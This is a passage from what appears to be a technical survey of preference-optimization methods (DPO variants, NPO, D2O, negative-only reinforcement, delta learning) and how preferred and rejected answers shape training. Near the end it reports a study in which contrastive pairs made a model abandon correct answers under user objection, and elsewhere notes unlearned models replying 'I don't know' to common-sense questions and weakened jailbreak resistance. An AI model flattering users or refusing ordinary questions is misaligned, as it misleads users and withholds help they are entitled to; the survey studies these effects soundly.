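The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so a simpler rule that drops any pair whose answers get the same label might provide much of the same benefit. For faults that are harder to label than refusal, a score computed from the model's own embeddings would be more useful.

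Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, and they don't claim that catastrophic cases are typical. If the log-probability of a 100-token answer falls by 8 and the fall is spread evenly, each token becomes only about 8% less likely. A chat question also has many good answers that could gain the lost probability, but a mathematics problem has so few that almost any displacement does harm.

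When DPO lowers the probability of preferred answers, the fall may be uneven across tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that it is concentrated on outlier tokens, and gives this as part of the reason DPO can still improve a model's writing. The paper traces this displacement to DPO's implicit reward, which is not constrained to stay normalised across answers outside the training data. It proposes a regulariser that acts mainly on low-probability tokens.

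### Holding the preferred answer up

The simplest remedy is the SFT term that CPO, SLiC and ORPO already contain. Razin and colleagues show that an SFT term with weight λ adds λ‖∇ log π(y+ | x)‖² to the rate at which the log-probability of the preferred answer y+ changes. This quantity is never negative, so the term always pushes that log-probability up, though not always enough to outweigh the rest of the loss.

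The drawback is that the model imitates everything in y+, including its length, style and any mistakes, even when the model's own answers are better.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when needed. As Razin and colleagues describe it, the method gives the preferred answer's log-probability extra weight, but only while that log-probability is below its starting value. With T₊ for the log-ratio of y+ to the reference model, the loss can be written as

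−log σ(r₊ − r₋ − λβ · max(0, −T₊))

At β = 0.1, DPO gives the same loss of 0.474 whether the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses are +2 and −3 or −8 and −13. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive keeps that loss for the first case and raises it to 3.53 for the second.

This protects the probability of the answer as a whole, so some of its tokens can still become less likely if others become more likely to compensate. It also discourages benign displacement and deliberately lowering the probability of both answers, which APO-down allows.

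### Weakening the push on the negative

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave y+ alone and multiply the rejected answer's reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(r₊ − f · r₋)

With f = 0.9, the loss is now slightly lower in the case above where y+ gained probability (0.486) than in the other case (0.525).

Yang, Jiang and colleagues analyze a single training step and find that the method usually widens the margin less than DPO would. Compared with DPO, the step changes the log-probability of y+ by an amount proportional to 1 − f and to the inner product of the two answers' gradients. When the answers are similar, this inner product is positive, so y+ ends up more probable than under DPO. For a Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback, the step left y+ more probable than DPO would for 71.4% of pairs, but left the margin smaller for 81.7%.

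Experiments with different values of f showed the same trade-off. Lower values kept the preferred answers more likely but made the model worse at ranking the pairs. Perplexity on held-out preferred answers was 4.5 at f = 0.95 and 19.0 after DPO, so a typical token in those answers was about four times as likely at f = 0.95.

That large recovery in likelihood did not bring an equally large gain in quality. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers to conversational questions out of 10, Llama scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with plain DPO. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including some that changed f during training. Seven of them beat DPO on Llama, the best scoring 6.74, and three beat it on Qwen 2 7B, the best scoring 7.04 against DPO's 6.88. With 16 attempts, a few wins could be luck. In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift with f close to 1 beat DPO consistently. However,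 the judge in that comparison had a reference answer from the dataset and gave answers credit for resembling it, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, protect both answers. Their loss, published in February 2026, has three parts and no reference model. The first is an SFT term on y+. The second is a penalty on tokens of y− that become too unlikely:

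λ_l · average over tokens of [log(1 + exp(−log p − δ))]^2.5

With the paper's setting of δ = 1.25, the bracketed expression is 0.04 for a token with 90% probability, 0.4 at 29% and 21 at 1%. The third part widens the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and has no effect once the gap reaches 1.5.

The second part is meant to preserve the good grammar and sound reasoning that make up most of a rejected answer. But it protects the mistaken tokens too. If y− names Sydney as the capital, the penalty discourages lowering the probability of "Sydney" to 1% just as it discourages lowering that of "the". This could be a serious weakness for faults that a model must almost never commit, such as giving out instructions for a poison. Afanasyev and Iov tested only general helpfulness.

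They trained three models on UltraFeedback, starting from SFT versions of their own:

| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
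| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score among the trained versions of each model, although Qwen3-4B had scored 5.95 before this training. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher than SLIME on Llama, and SLIME's leads over DPO on the other two models were within the margin of error.

Most of SLIME's gain on Gemma seems to come from the SFT term. Without it, the MT-Bench score dropped from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's. Removing the protection for rejected tokens lowered the score to 5.74. Afanasyev and Iov read SimPO's collapse on Gemma as evidence that margin losses make a model unlearn good answers, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm that displacement was the cause. SLIME has seven constants to tune.

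*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty that keeps the model near its reference. It looks for replacements for the KL divergence that resist displacement and still lead to a usable loss.

### Close pairs or distinct pairs

Filtering leaves the loss unchanged but discards data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues could keep up to 15% of the pairs before refusal rates began to fall again. They conclude that developers should choose pairs with clearly distinct answers.

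Minimal revision, as in CLAIR, seems to require the opposite, a pair of similar answers. If an editor changes only the sentence about Australia's capital, the two answers will probably have similar hidden embeddings at most positions. "Canberra" and "Sydney" may also have similar unembeddings, since both are names of Australian cities.

The two pieces of advice concern different kinds of similarity, so they conflict less than they appear to. The pairs that damaged Llama's refusals were separate samples that agreed on the behaviour the training was meant to change, not minimal edits. A harmful answer and a refusal edited from it could share many words and still differ on that behaviour. Edit distance also failed to predict displacement in ordinary preference data, so similar wording is a poor guide to how similar two responses are inside the model.

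Still, very small edits can go wrong. Pal and colleagues produced displacement in controlled settings with pairs only a few characters apart, and Chen and colleagues ruined a model by running DPO on answers with two tokens swapped. CHES may not suit such pairs. Two identical answers have a score of 0, which can be higher than the score of a clearly distinct pair, yet under DPO they produce no gradient and so no displacement. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found such a pair in UltraFeedback, where the preferred and rejected answers are both the single word "Female". The derivation of CHES also assumes, for simplicity, that the two answers begin with different tokens, whereas a revision often keeps the opening of the draft.

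Some evidence supports keeping close pairs and changing the loss. CLAIR's revisions worked better with APO-zero than with DPO on knowledge and reasoning questions, as one would expect if displacement was part of DPO's difficulty. The theorem behind DPO-Shift also supports this approach, since reducing the downward push on y−'s probability helps y+ most when the two answers' gradients are aligned.

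*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and uses a curriculum that moves from easier examples to harder ones. With a Llama 3 8B model trained on UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) also keeps pairs that are too alike for a margin loss. It treats each pair as a hint about which way an underlying objective improves, without training the model to widen the gap between the two answers.

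Both methods address pairs that are hard to separate for any reason, including weak or doubtful labels. A sycophantic answer and its minimal revision differ only slightly but have a clear label, so such a pair may behave differently. None of these studies tested this directly by correcting the same fault with edits of different sizes, then tracking the probability of y+ and how often the fault occurs. A developer can compute CHES scores in one pass through the data before training, and can monitor during training whether the corrected answers are losing probability and what the model outputs instead.

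## Training on bad answers alone

Developers can often find bad answers more easily than good ones. Users report bad answers and testers provoke them, but a competent editor has to write each correction. Training on the bad answers alone would save that work and avoid the risk that the model imitates a flawed correction. However, the data would contain no examples of what the model should write instead.

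### How gradient ascent destroys a model

The simplest approach is gradient ascent, which reverses supervised fine-tuning by increasing the loss −log π(y− | x) on each bad answer. Researchers have used it mainly for machine unlearning, where the goal is to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, such as private records.

Gradient ascent lowers the bad answer's log p without limit, so the parameters keep moving long after the model has stopped producing that answer. The same unbounded objective ruined Rafailov and colleagues' baseline. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that in a simple logistic regression the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

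Zhang and colleagues also tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters first learned about all the authors and was then trained to forget some of them. Its performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish. Its forgetting score rose only briefly, because the test compares it with a model that never saw those authors but still writes coherent sentences. Stopping early can prevent the collapse, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

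### A push that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO) takes DPO's loss and deletes the term for the preferred answer:

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (π(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x))^β)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the term that lowers y− in the NCA loss. It can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

The table shows this weight for a 100-token answer with β = 0.1. The middle column shows how much each token's probability falls if the change is spread evenly across the answer.

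| Log-ratio of y− to the reference | Fall per token | Weight W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| −10 | 10% | 0.54 |
| −30 | 26% | 0.09 |
| −50 | 39% | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent would give every row a weight of 1. A smaller β makes NPO's weight fade more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the logistic regression, NPO's distance from the starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

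The weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, so it can stay high after training has removed the actual mistake. If training cuts the probability of "Sydney" from 60% to 1% and leaves every other token's probability unchanged, the log-ratio is only −4.1 and the weight is still 0.80. NPO would keep penalising the harmless sightseeing advice at nearly full strength.

*Simplicity Prevails* (2025) criticises the use of a reference model more generally. Comparing each answer with its starting probability can divide training effort poorly between examples that are easy to forget and those that are hard to forget. The weight also gives little protection early in training, since it starts at 1 for every example.

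On TOFU, NPO still did much better than gradient ascent. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO-based methods passed the forgetting test. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss (an SFT term on the data to be kept) passed and largely preserved the model's other abilities. A moderate retain loss even improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

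However, success on TOFU is a poor guide to success in alignment. The NPO model answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent, false statements, as a model that had never read about them might. By that standard, a model that stopped naming Sydney as Australia's capital and named Melbourne instead would have done well, even though Melbourne is also wrong. The replacement answer matters more when developers apply NPO to deception, which a later section covers.

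The answers that models give after NPO training, in place of the suppressed ones, are at least not random. Wang and colleagues trained two small Llama 3.2 models with NPO on TOFU and collected the final models' answers. They then calculated that an NPO update at any of the earlier checkpoints they examined would have made those answers more likely. Training on negatives alone therefore seems to move a model toward a stable set of answers, although nobody has chosen them.

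### Human negatives against the model's own answers

Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) gives the model something to hold on to. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, designed it because many answers that people had labelled as preferred in safety datasets were themselves harmful. They kept only the human-labelled negatives and compared each one with several answers sampled from the model itself. If T(y) is an answer's log-ratio to the reference model, the loss is

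L_D2O = −log σ(β · average of T(y_i) − α · T(y−))

where the y_i are K of the model's own answers. With K = 1 and α = β, this is DPO with a self-generated preferred answer. Averaging over more answers reduces the influence of any that happen to be harmful. The experiments used K = 11 and set both constants to 0.1.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a human-labelled safety dataset. Two reward models scored the results for harmfulness and helpfulness.

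| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.61 |
| SFT on human-preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 33.20 |
| Gradient ascent on negatives | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.63 |
| D2O without the model's own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | not reported |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 38.61 |
| DPO on human negatives and the model's own answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 38.64 |
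| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.66 |

D2O reduced harmfulness the most and left MMLU scores unchanged, but it made the model less helpful. DPO on the same data reduced harmfulness less and kept the original helpfulness, so D2O's averaging traded some helpfulness for greater safety.

The fourth row is the closest to training on negatives alone, because D2O's loss has the same form as NPO's without the model's own answers. This version did about as well as DPO on human-labelled pairs. This suggests the human-preferred answers in this dataset contributed little, which fits Duan and colleagues' complaint about the quality of those answers.

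In D2O, people labelled only the negative answers, but the model also received instructions describing the desired behaviour. The researchers added these instructions, including moral ones, to the prompts when sampling the model's own answers. Without them, harmfulness was 1.09, barely below Alpaca's original score.

These results are from 2024, and the model was weak even then. An MMLU score of 38.6 isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it leaves little room to detect a loss of knowledge.

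### Penalising wrong solutions

The best-known success of negative-only training comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Negative sample reinforcement used only the wrong solutions and lowered their probability, while positive-only training used only the correct ones and raised theirs. The researchers also ran PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that use both kinds of solution.

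They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can find a correct solution at all. The table gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
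| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, negative-only training came close to PPO and GRPO without reinforcing any correct solutions. With 256 attempts (Pass@256), the model trained this way scored higher than the other trained models on all three tests, although its lead over GRPO on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, was a single problem. Positive-only training made the model concentrate on a few successful solutions, and its Pass@256 fell below the untrained model's on every test.

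Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Negative-only training raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the original model with that mode on. Positive-only training didn't improve the score.

The method avoids a quick collapse because its negatives are on-policy. A wrong token with a probability of 1% has its score lowered by 0.99 when the model samples it, but the model does so only about once in a hundred attempts. The average reduction is p(1 − p), or about 0.01, where p is the token's probability. Gradient ascent on a fixed set of bad answers would lower the score by the full 0.99 every time. Zhu and colleagues still saw performance decline after hundreds of steps. Adding the correct solutions back with a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

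### What the mathematics results depend on

Penalising wrong solutions works well only if good ones are already among the model's likely alternatives. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so training mostly had to make wrong solutions less likely. The share it could solve within 256 attempts was still 96.9% after training.

Other models have responded less well. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative-only training matched a stronger variant of GRPO at 32 attempts. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and ended up producing garbled characters. The training also damaged the reasoning of a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and was already good at mathematics, so a strong starting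 point doesn't guarantee success.

Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and wrongly answers Sydney. If it assigns Melbourne a higher probability than Canberra, training against Sydney can shift probability to Melbourne through the squeezing effect. If the model keeps sampling answers during training, it will then answer Melbourne, the checker will mark that wrong, and training can lower Melbourne's probability too. Training can therefore correct its own side effects as long as the checker catches every error.

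A judge that grades answers on values will miss some bad ones. If it flags only open agreement with the user's mistake, training may shift probability to answers that avoid mentioning the capital, and no later update will penalise them. Questions about values also seldom have a clear line between right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that training with a reward model often scores answers relative to others in the same batch, so a decent answer can count as a negative when the others are better.

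Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, tested negative-only training on open-ended medical questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that combined a judge model's rating with measures of similarity to a reference answer, and treated every answer that scored below its prompt's average as a negative. On one test set, the judge's score was 0.544 after negative-only training, 0.649 after GRPO and 0.783 after positive-only training. On the other, the scores were much closer (0.702, 0.744 and 0.738, in the same order). Negative-only training beat positive-only training on both similarity measures, so it kept the answers relevant but improved the quality rated by the judge less. Medical quality differs from honesty and harmlessness, but all three lack a simple checker.

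### Choosing which negatives to unlearn

Some bad answers aren't worth training against. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, drew 150 random groups of 32 negatives and made Llama 2 unlearn each group separately. Some groups improved the model's expected reward, but others lowered it. For a single negative, they show that the change is approximately

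−(ω/2) ∇J · ∇L

where J is the expected reward, L is the log-probability of the negative and ω is the weight given to unlearning it. Unlearning helps when the parameter changes that make the bad answer less likely also raise the expected reward.

Unlearning to Align (U2A), a method presented at ICML in 2026, repeatedly selects the negative samples with the largest estimated gain and then adjusts their weights. Most negatives had a gain near zero.

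The choice of negatives made a large difference on SafeRLHF. Gradient ascent on all the negatives left one measure of attack success against Llama 3.1 8B at 83%, compared with 85% before training, and raised perplexity from 7.6 to 20.4, which means the model became considerably worse at predicting text. With U2A's selection, attack success fell to 16%, but perplexity was still 17.9. Selection helped NPO less, cutting attack success from 86% to 70% while perplexity rose from 11.2 to 20.2.

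After gradient ascent with U2A on UltraFeedback, the same model won 24.8% of length-corrected comparisons, up from 10.6% and close to DPO's 25.3%. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, U2A had no clear advantage over DPO or PPO. They conclude that a model also has to learn what to generate, and their results improved when they added positive examples.

U2A also needs a reward function to estimate which negatives are worth unlearning. Developers usually train such functions on preference pairs, so the method still depends on positive examples, though it needs fewer of them for the unlearning itself.

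### The case for prohibitions

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that negative training works because it avoids a problem with preference comparisons. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they plan to do. The right amount of detail for an expert, for example, is wrong for a beginner. Accuracy, tone and length also affect one another. A comparison reduces all of this to one bit, and two comparisons from different contexts can conflict. More data won't resolve these conflicts, and the model can learn a shortcut such as agreeing with the user.

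Cheng argues that people can check a prohibition such as "Do not fabricate citations" without agreeing on what the ideal answer would be, because an answer either violates it or doesn't. Each new prohibition rules out more answers and never readmits one already excluded. With enough prohibitions, almost all the remaining answers should be acceptable, and the model can use its existing competence to produce one. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of confirming cases can prove.

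Some prohibitions don't depend on context. An answer that calls Sydney the capital of Australia is false whoever asks, and a rule against affirming falsehoods doesn't reward flattery. But many prohibitions depend on context as much as preferences do. A rule against revealing private data has to let users ask about their own records. A question about a lethal dose could come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. Prohibitions can also conflict, as when a model can't avoid deceiving a user without revealing someone else's secret.

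Even a perfectly consistent list of bad answers would not make training converge. A gradient step only changes the probabilities of answers, rather than removing any from the set of possible ones, and it does so through parameters that all answers share. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", some became more likely to say "Yes". A later update can therefore bring back an answer that an earlier one suppressed.

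A model that refuses every request satisfies the prohibitions on malware, fabricated citations and private data, but it is useless. Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this on TOFU, where models trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors began giving the same reply to common-sense questions. A developer could also prohibit unhelpful answers, but applying that rule would require the judgement about what is helpful that Cheng hoped to avoid.

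Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions. The paper proposes keeping preference learning for these qualities and using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

The evidence Cheng cites is weaker than the paper suggests. Cheng claims that negative-only training works as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the PPO and GRPO runs in Zhu and colleagues' study used an automatic checker on mathematics problems, not human feedback. NPO was tested mainly on making models forget chosen data, D2O also trains on the model's own answers, and KTO uses good examples as well as bad ones. Constitutional AI, which Cheng offers as a template, fine-tuned its model on corrected answers and then used comparisons between answers.

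Duan and colleagues' results give the narrower proposal some support. When they added high-quality positive answers to D2O's training of a small model, Phi-3-mini, harmfulness hardly changed (from −15.13 to −15.35), while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. The added answers helped mainly with the qualities that Cheng leaves to preference learning. But both versions also trained on the model's own answers, so neither shows what training on prohibitions alone would have achieved.

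## How much each half of the pair contributes

A model can improve by training only on corrections, as in supervised fine-tuning, or only on wrong answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Several studies since 2025 have tried to measure how much each half of the pair contributes when a model trains on both, and their results seem at first to disagree.

### Changing one answer at a time

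Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, gathered five answers to each prompt and had a reward model rank them. They then ran DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1. In one series of runs they always used the best answer as y+ and varied y−, and in the other they always used the worst answer as y− and varied y+. The table gives the results for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 on length-corrected AlpacaEval, 46.8 on TruthfulQA and 76.8 on GSM8K.

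| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Replacing the worst rejected answer with a high-ranked one lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.9 points, while replacing the best preferred answer with a low-ranked one lowered it by 10.7 points.

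A better preferred answer also widens the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. When they held the gap roughly constant, better preferred answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. When they kept the preferred answers identical and widened the gap by about as many reward-model points as quality had improved before, the gain was only 0.8 and 1.4 points. They conclude that the quality of the preferred answer is the dominant factor.

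The negatives hardly seem to matter on AlpacaEval, but they did improve truthfulness and instruction following. SFT on the best answers alone scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, within the range of the four DPO runs that used the same answers as y+. It scored lower than all four runs on TruthfulQA (57.1, against 58.6 to 62.2) and IFEval (74.1, against 76.0 to 77.4).

Pan and colleagues also tried drawing each negative from the current model during training. The results were close to those of SFT (37.6 on AlpacaEval and 58.0 on TruthfulQA), and they prove that this should happen when β is small, where DPO gives every pair nearly the same weight. If a model lowers the log-probability of its own answers in proportion to how often it produces them, the gradients average to zero, because the probabilities must still sum to one. This leaves only the SFT gradient and a small penalty for moving away from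 the reference model. The gradients cancel only if the negatives are an unselected sample of the model's answers, so they don't cancel when a checker picks out only the wrong answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

One result from the same paper suggests that the choice of negatives matters more than the quality ranking implies. Mixing in on-policy rejected answers as 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, a bigger change than any from varying the rank of y−, though TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

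Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the negatives in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, using the same working solutions from GPT-4o as the preferred answers throughout. Every rejected answer failed at least one test. In all 18 combinations they tried, failures from smaller models worked better as negatives than failures from the model being trained, which developers often use. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing failures it produced before this training with failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

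The researchers also tested what a negative has to contain. With gibberish of the same length as y−, the three larger students did about as well as with further SFT on y+. Real failures attached to the wrong prompts beat gibberish by up to 1.28 points. With their code tokens shuffled, these mismatched failures still beat gibberish by up to 0.73 points. So part of the benefit came from the general character of the failed code rather than from any particular mistake.

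### Learning from two poor answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on pairs whose preferred answer is worse than its own, because training can move the model in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and past it. If so, the preferred answer doesn't set a ceiling on the model's quality.

The first experiment measured the number of sections with bold headings per answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9. SFT on answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-section answers as y+ and two-section answers as y− raised it to 81.1, and the model began turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three sections in both answers left it near the original level, at 6.1. From the three-versus-two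 pairs, the model had learned to write more headings even though both answers contained fewer than it already wrote, and the pairs set no upper limit.

The same thing happened with general quality, on a smaller scale. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs, starting from the same model, raised it to 64.5.

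The large-scale experiment trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues also used, on pairs of answers to about 265,000 prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer (y+) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one (y−), so model size alone determined the label.

| Model | Average over 11 tests | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (wrote y−) | 45.8 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 |
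| Qwen 2.5 3B (wrote y+) | 57.5 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO | 57.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| After DPO on Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

Tülu 3's developers had built their pairs from the answers of much stronger models and had GPT-4o rate them, which Geng and colleagues estimate cost about $10,000. The cheap pairs produced equally good results. Some of the gain may be ordinary imitation, since Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on competition mathematics against the student's 31.2. Imitation can't explain the gain on IFEval, where the student already outscored both models that wrote its training data.

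*Olmo 3* applies the idea to reasoning. A set of answers no longer worked as SFT targets, but pairing them with worse answers gave a useful signal.

### Why the difference can be enough

Pan and colleagues derived a formula that helps to explain these gains, although they used it to argue for the importance of y+. Let q+ and q− be the distributions from which a dataset's preferred and rejected answers come. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

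π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (q+(y | x) / q−(y | x))^(1/β)

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this reduces to q+, so the trained model's answers are exactly as good as the preferred ones. But developers usually set β near 0.1, which raises the ratio to about the tenth power.

Suppose a model corrects a user's mistake about Australia's capital 80% of the time, the source of y+ does so 70% of the time, and the source of y− 60%. SFT on y+ would pull the model down towards 70%. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of correcting the user by (0.7/0.6)^10, or 4.7, and the probability of failing to by (0.3/0.4)^10, or 0.06. After rescaling, the model corrects the user 99.7% of the time. Real training stops well short of this minimum, and the probabilities of different answers depend on shared parameters, but DPO still pushes the rate up.

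Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that assigns points to one of two classes. A vector θ describes each classifier, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the true vector θ*. Two teachers label random points, and the student trains to prefer the labels of the more accurate one. Where the teachers agree, the two updates cancel. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

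θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

where θ_c is the better teacher and θ_r the worse one. The part of this vector that points along θ* is the difference between the teachers' cosines with θ*. Accuracies of 70% and 60% correspond to cosines of 0.59 and 0.31, which leaves +0.28. This is positive even if the student, at 80% accuracy, is better than both.

The rest of the difference vector consists of the teachers' errors. These do harm when they line up with errors the student already makes, but random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so random errors barely line up. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Training has to stop in time, because a long enough run would make the student copy the whole difference vector, including the errors. The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but language models learn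 from much of the same text, so their errors may line up more often than random ones would.

### Limits of the difference

A wide score gap between the two answers doesn't guarantee a gain. Geng and colleagues paired answers from seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 combinations and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on pairs that matched a 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse and lowered the probability of both answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the student's own, lowering their probability suppresses good behaviour. DPO training on D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' "Stronger Preferred" data also did damage, so an excellent y+ doesn't guarantee a gain either.

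The student also learns unintended differences. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the Qwen pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so the pairs favored the less resistant model. But Tülu 3's own pairs also lowered the average, to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible.

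*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* gives clearer evidence by measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did so 12% of the time. Training it only on the pairs that contrast Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B raised the rate to 35%, while training it on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on this measure, but a search of the full preference dataset found no examples of the behaviour. SFT on that dataset's preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect depended on the contrast.

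Geng and colleagues' findings on the value of a better y+ are harder to reconcile with Pan and colleagues'. Both groups trained the same model. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of y+ mattered little once it matched the student's own level. Their weak pairs beat Tülu 3's on AlpacaEval, although GPT-4o gave their preferred answers an average of 3.98 out of 5 and Tülu 3's 4.44. Pan and colleagues found large gains on the same test from better preferred answers. Many of their lower-ranked answers may have been worse than the student's, which would make the two studies agree, but the studies scored quality on different scales, so this is hard to check. The weak effect of the gap in Pan and colleagues' data is easier to explain, since their gaps may already have been past the point where Geng and colleagues saw gains level off.

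### A separate model for wrong answers

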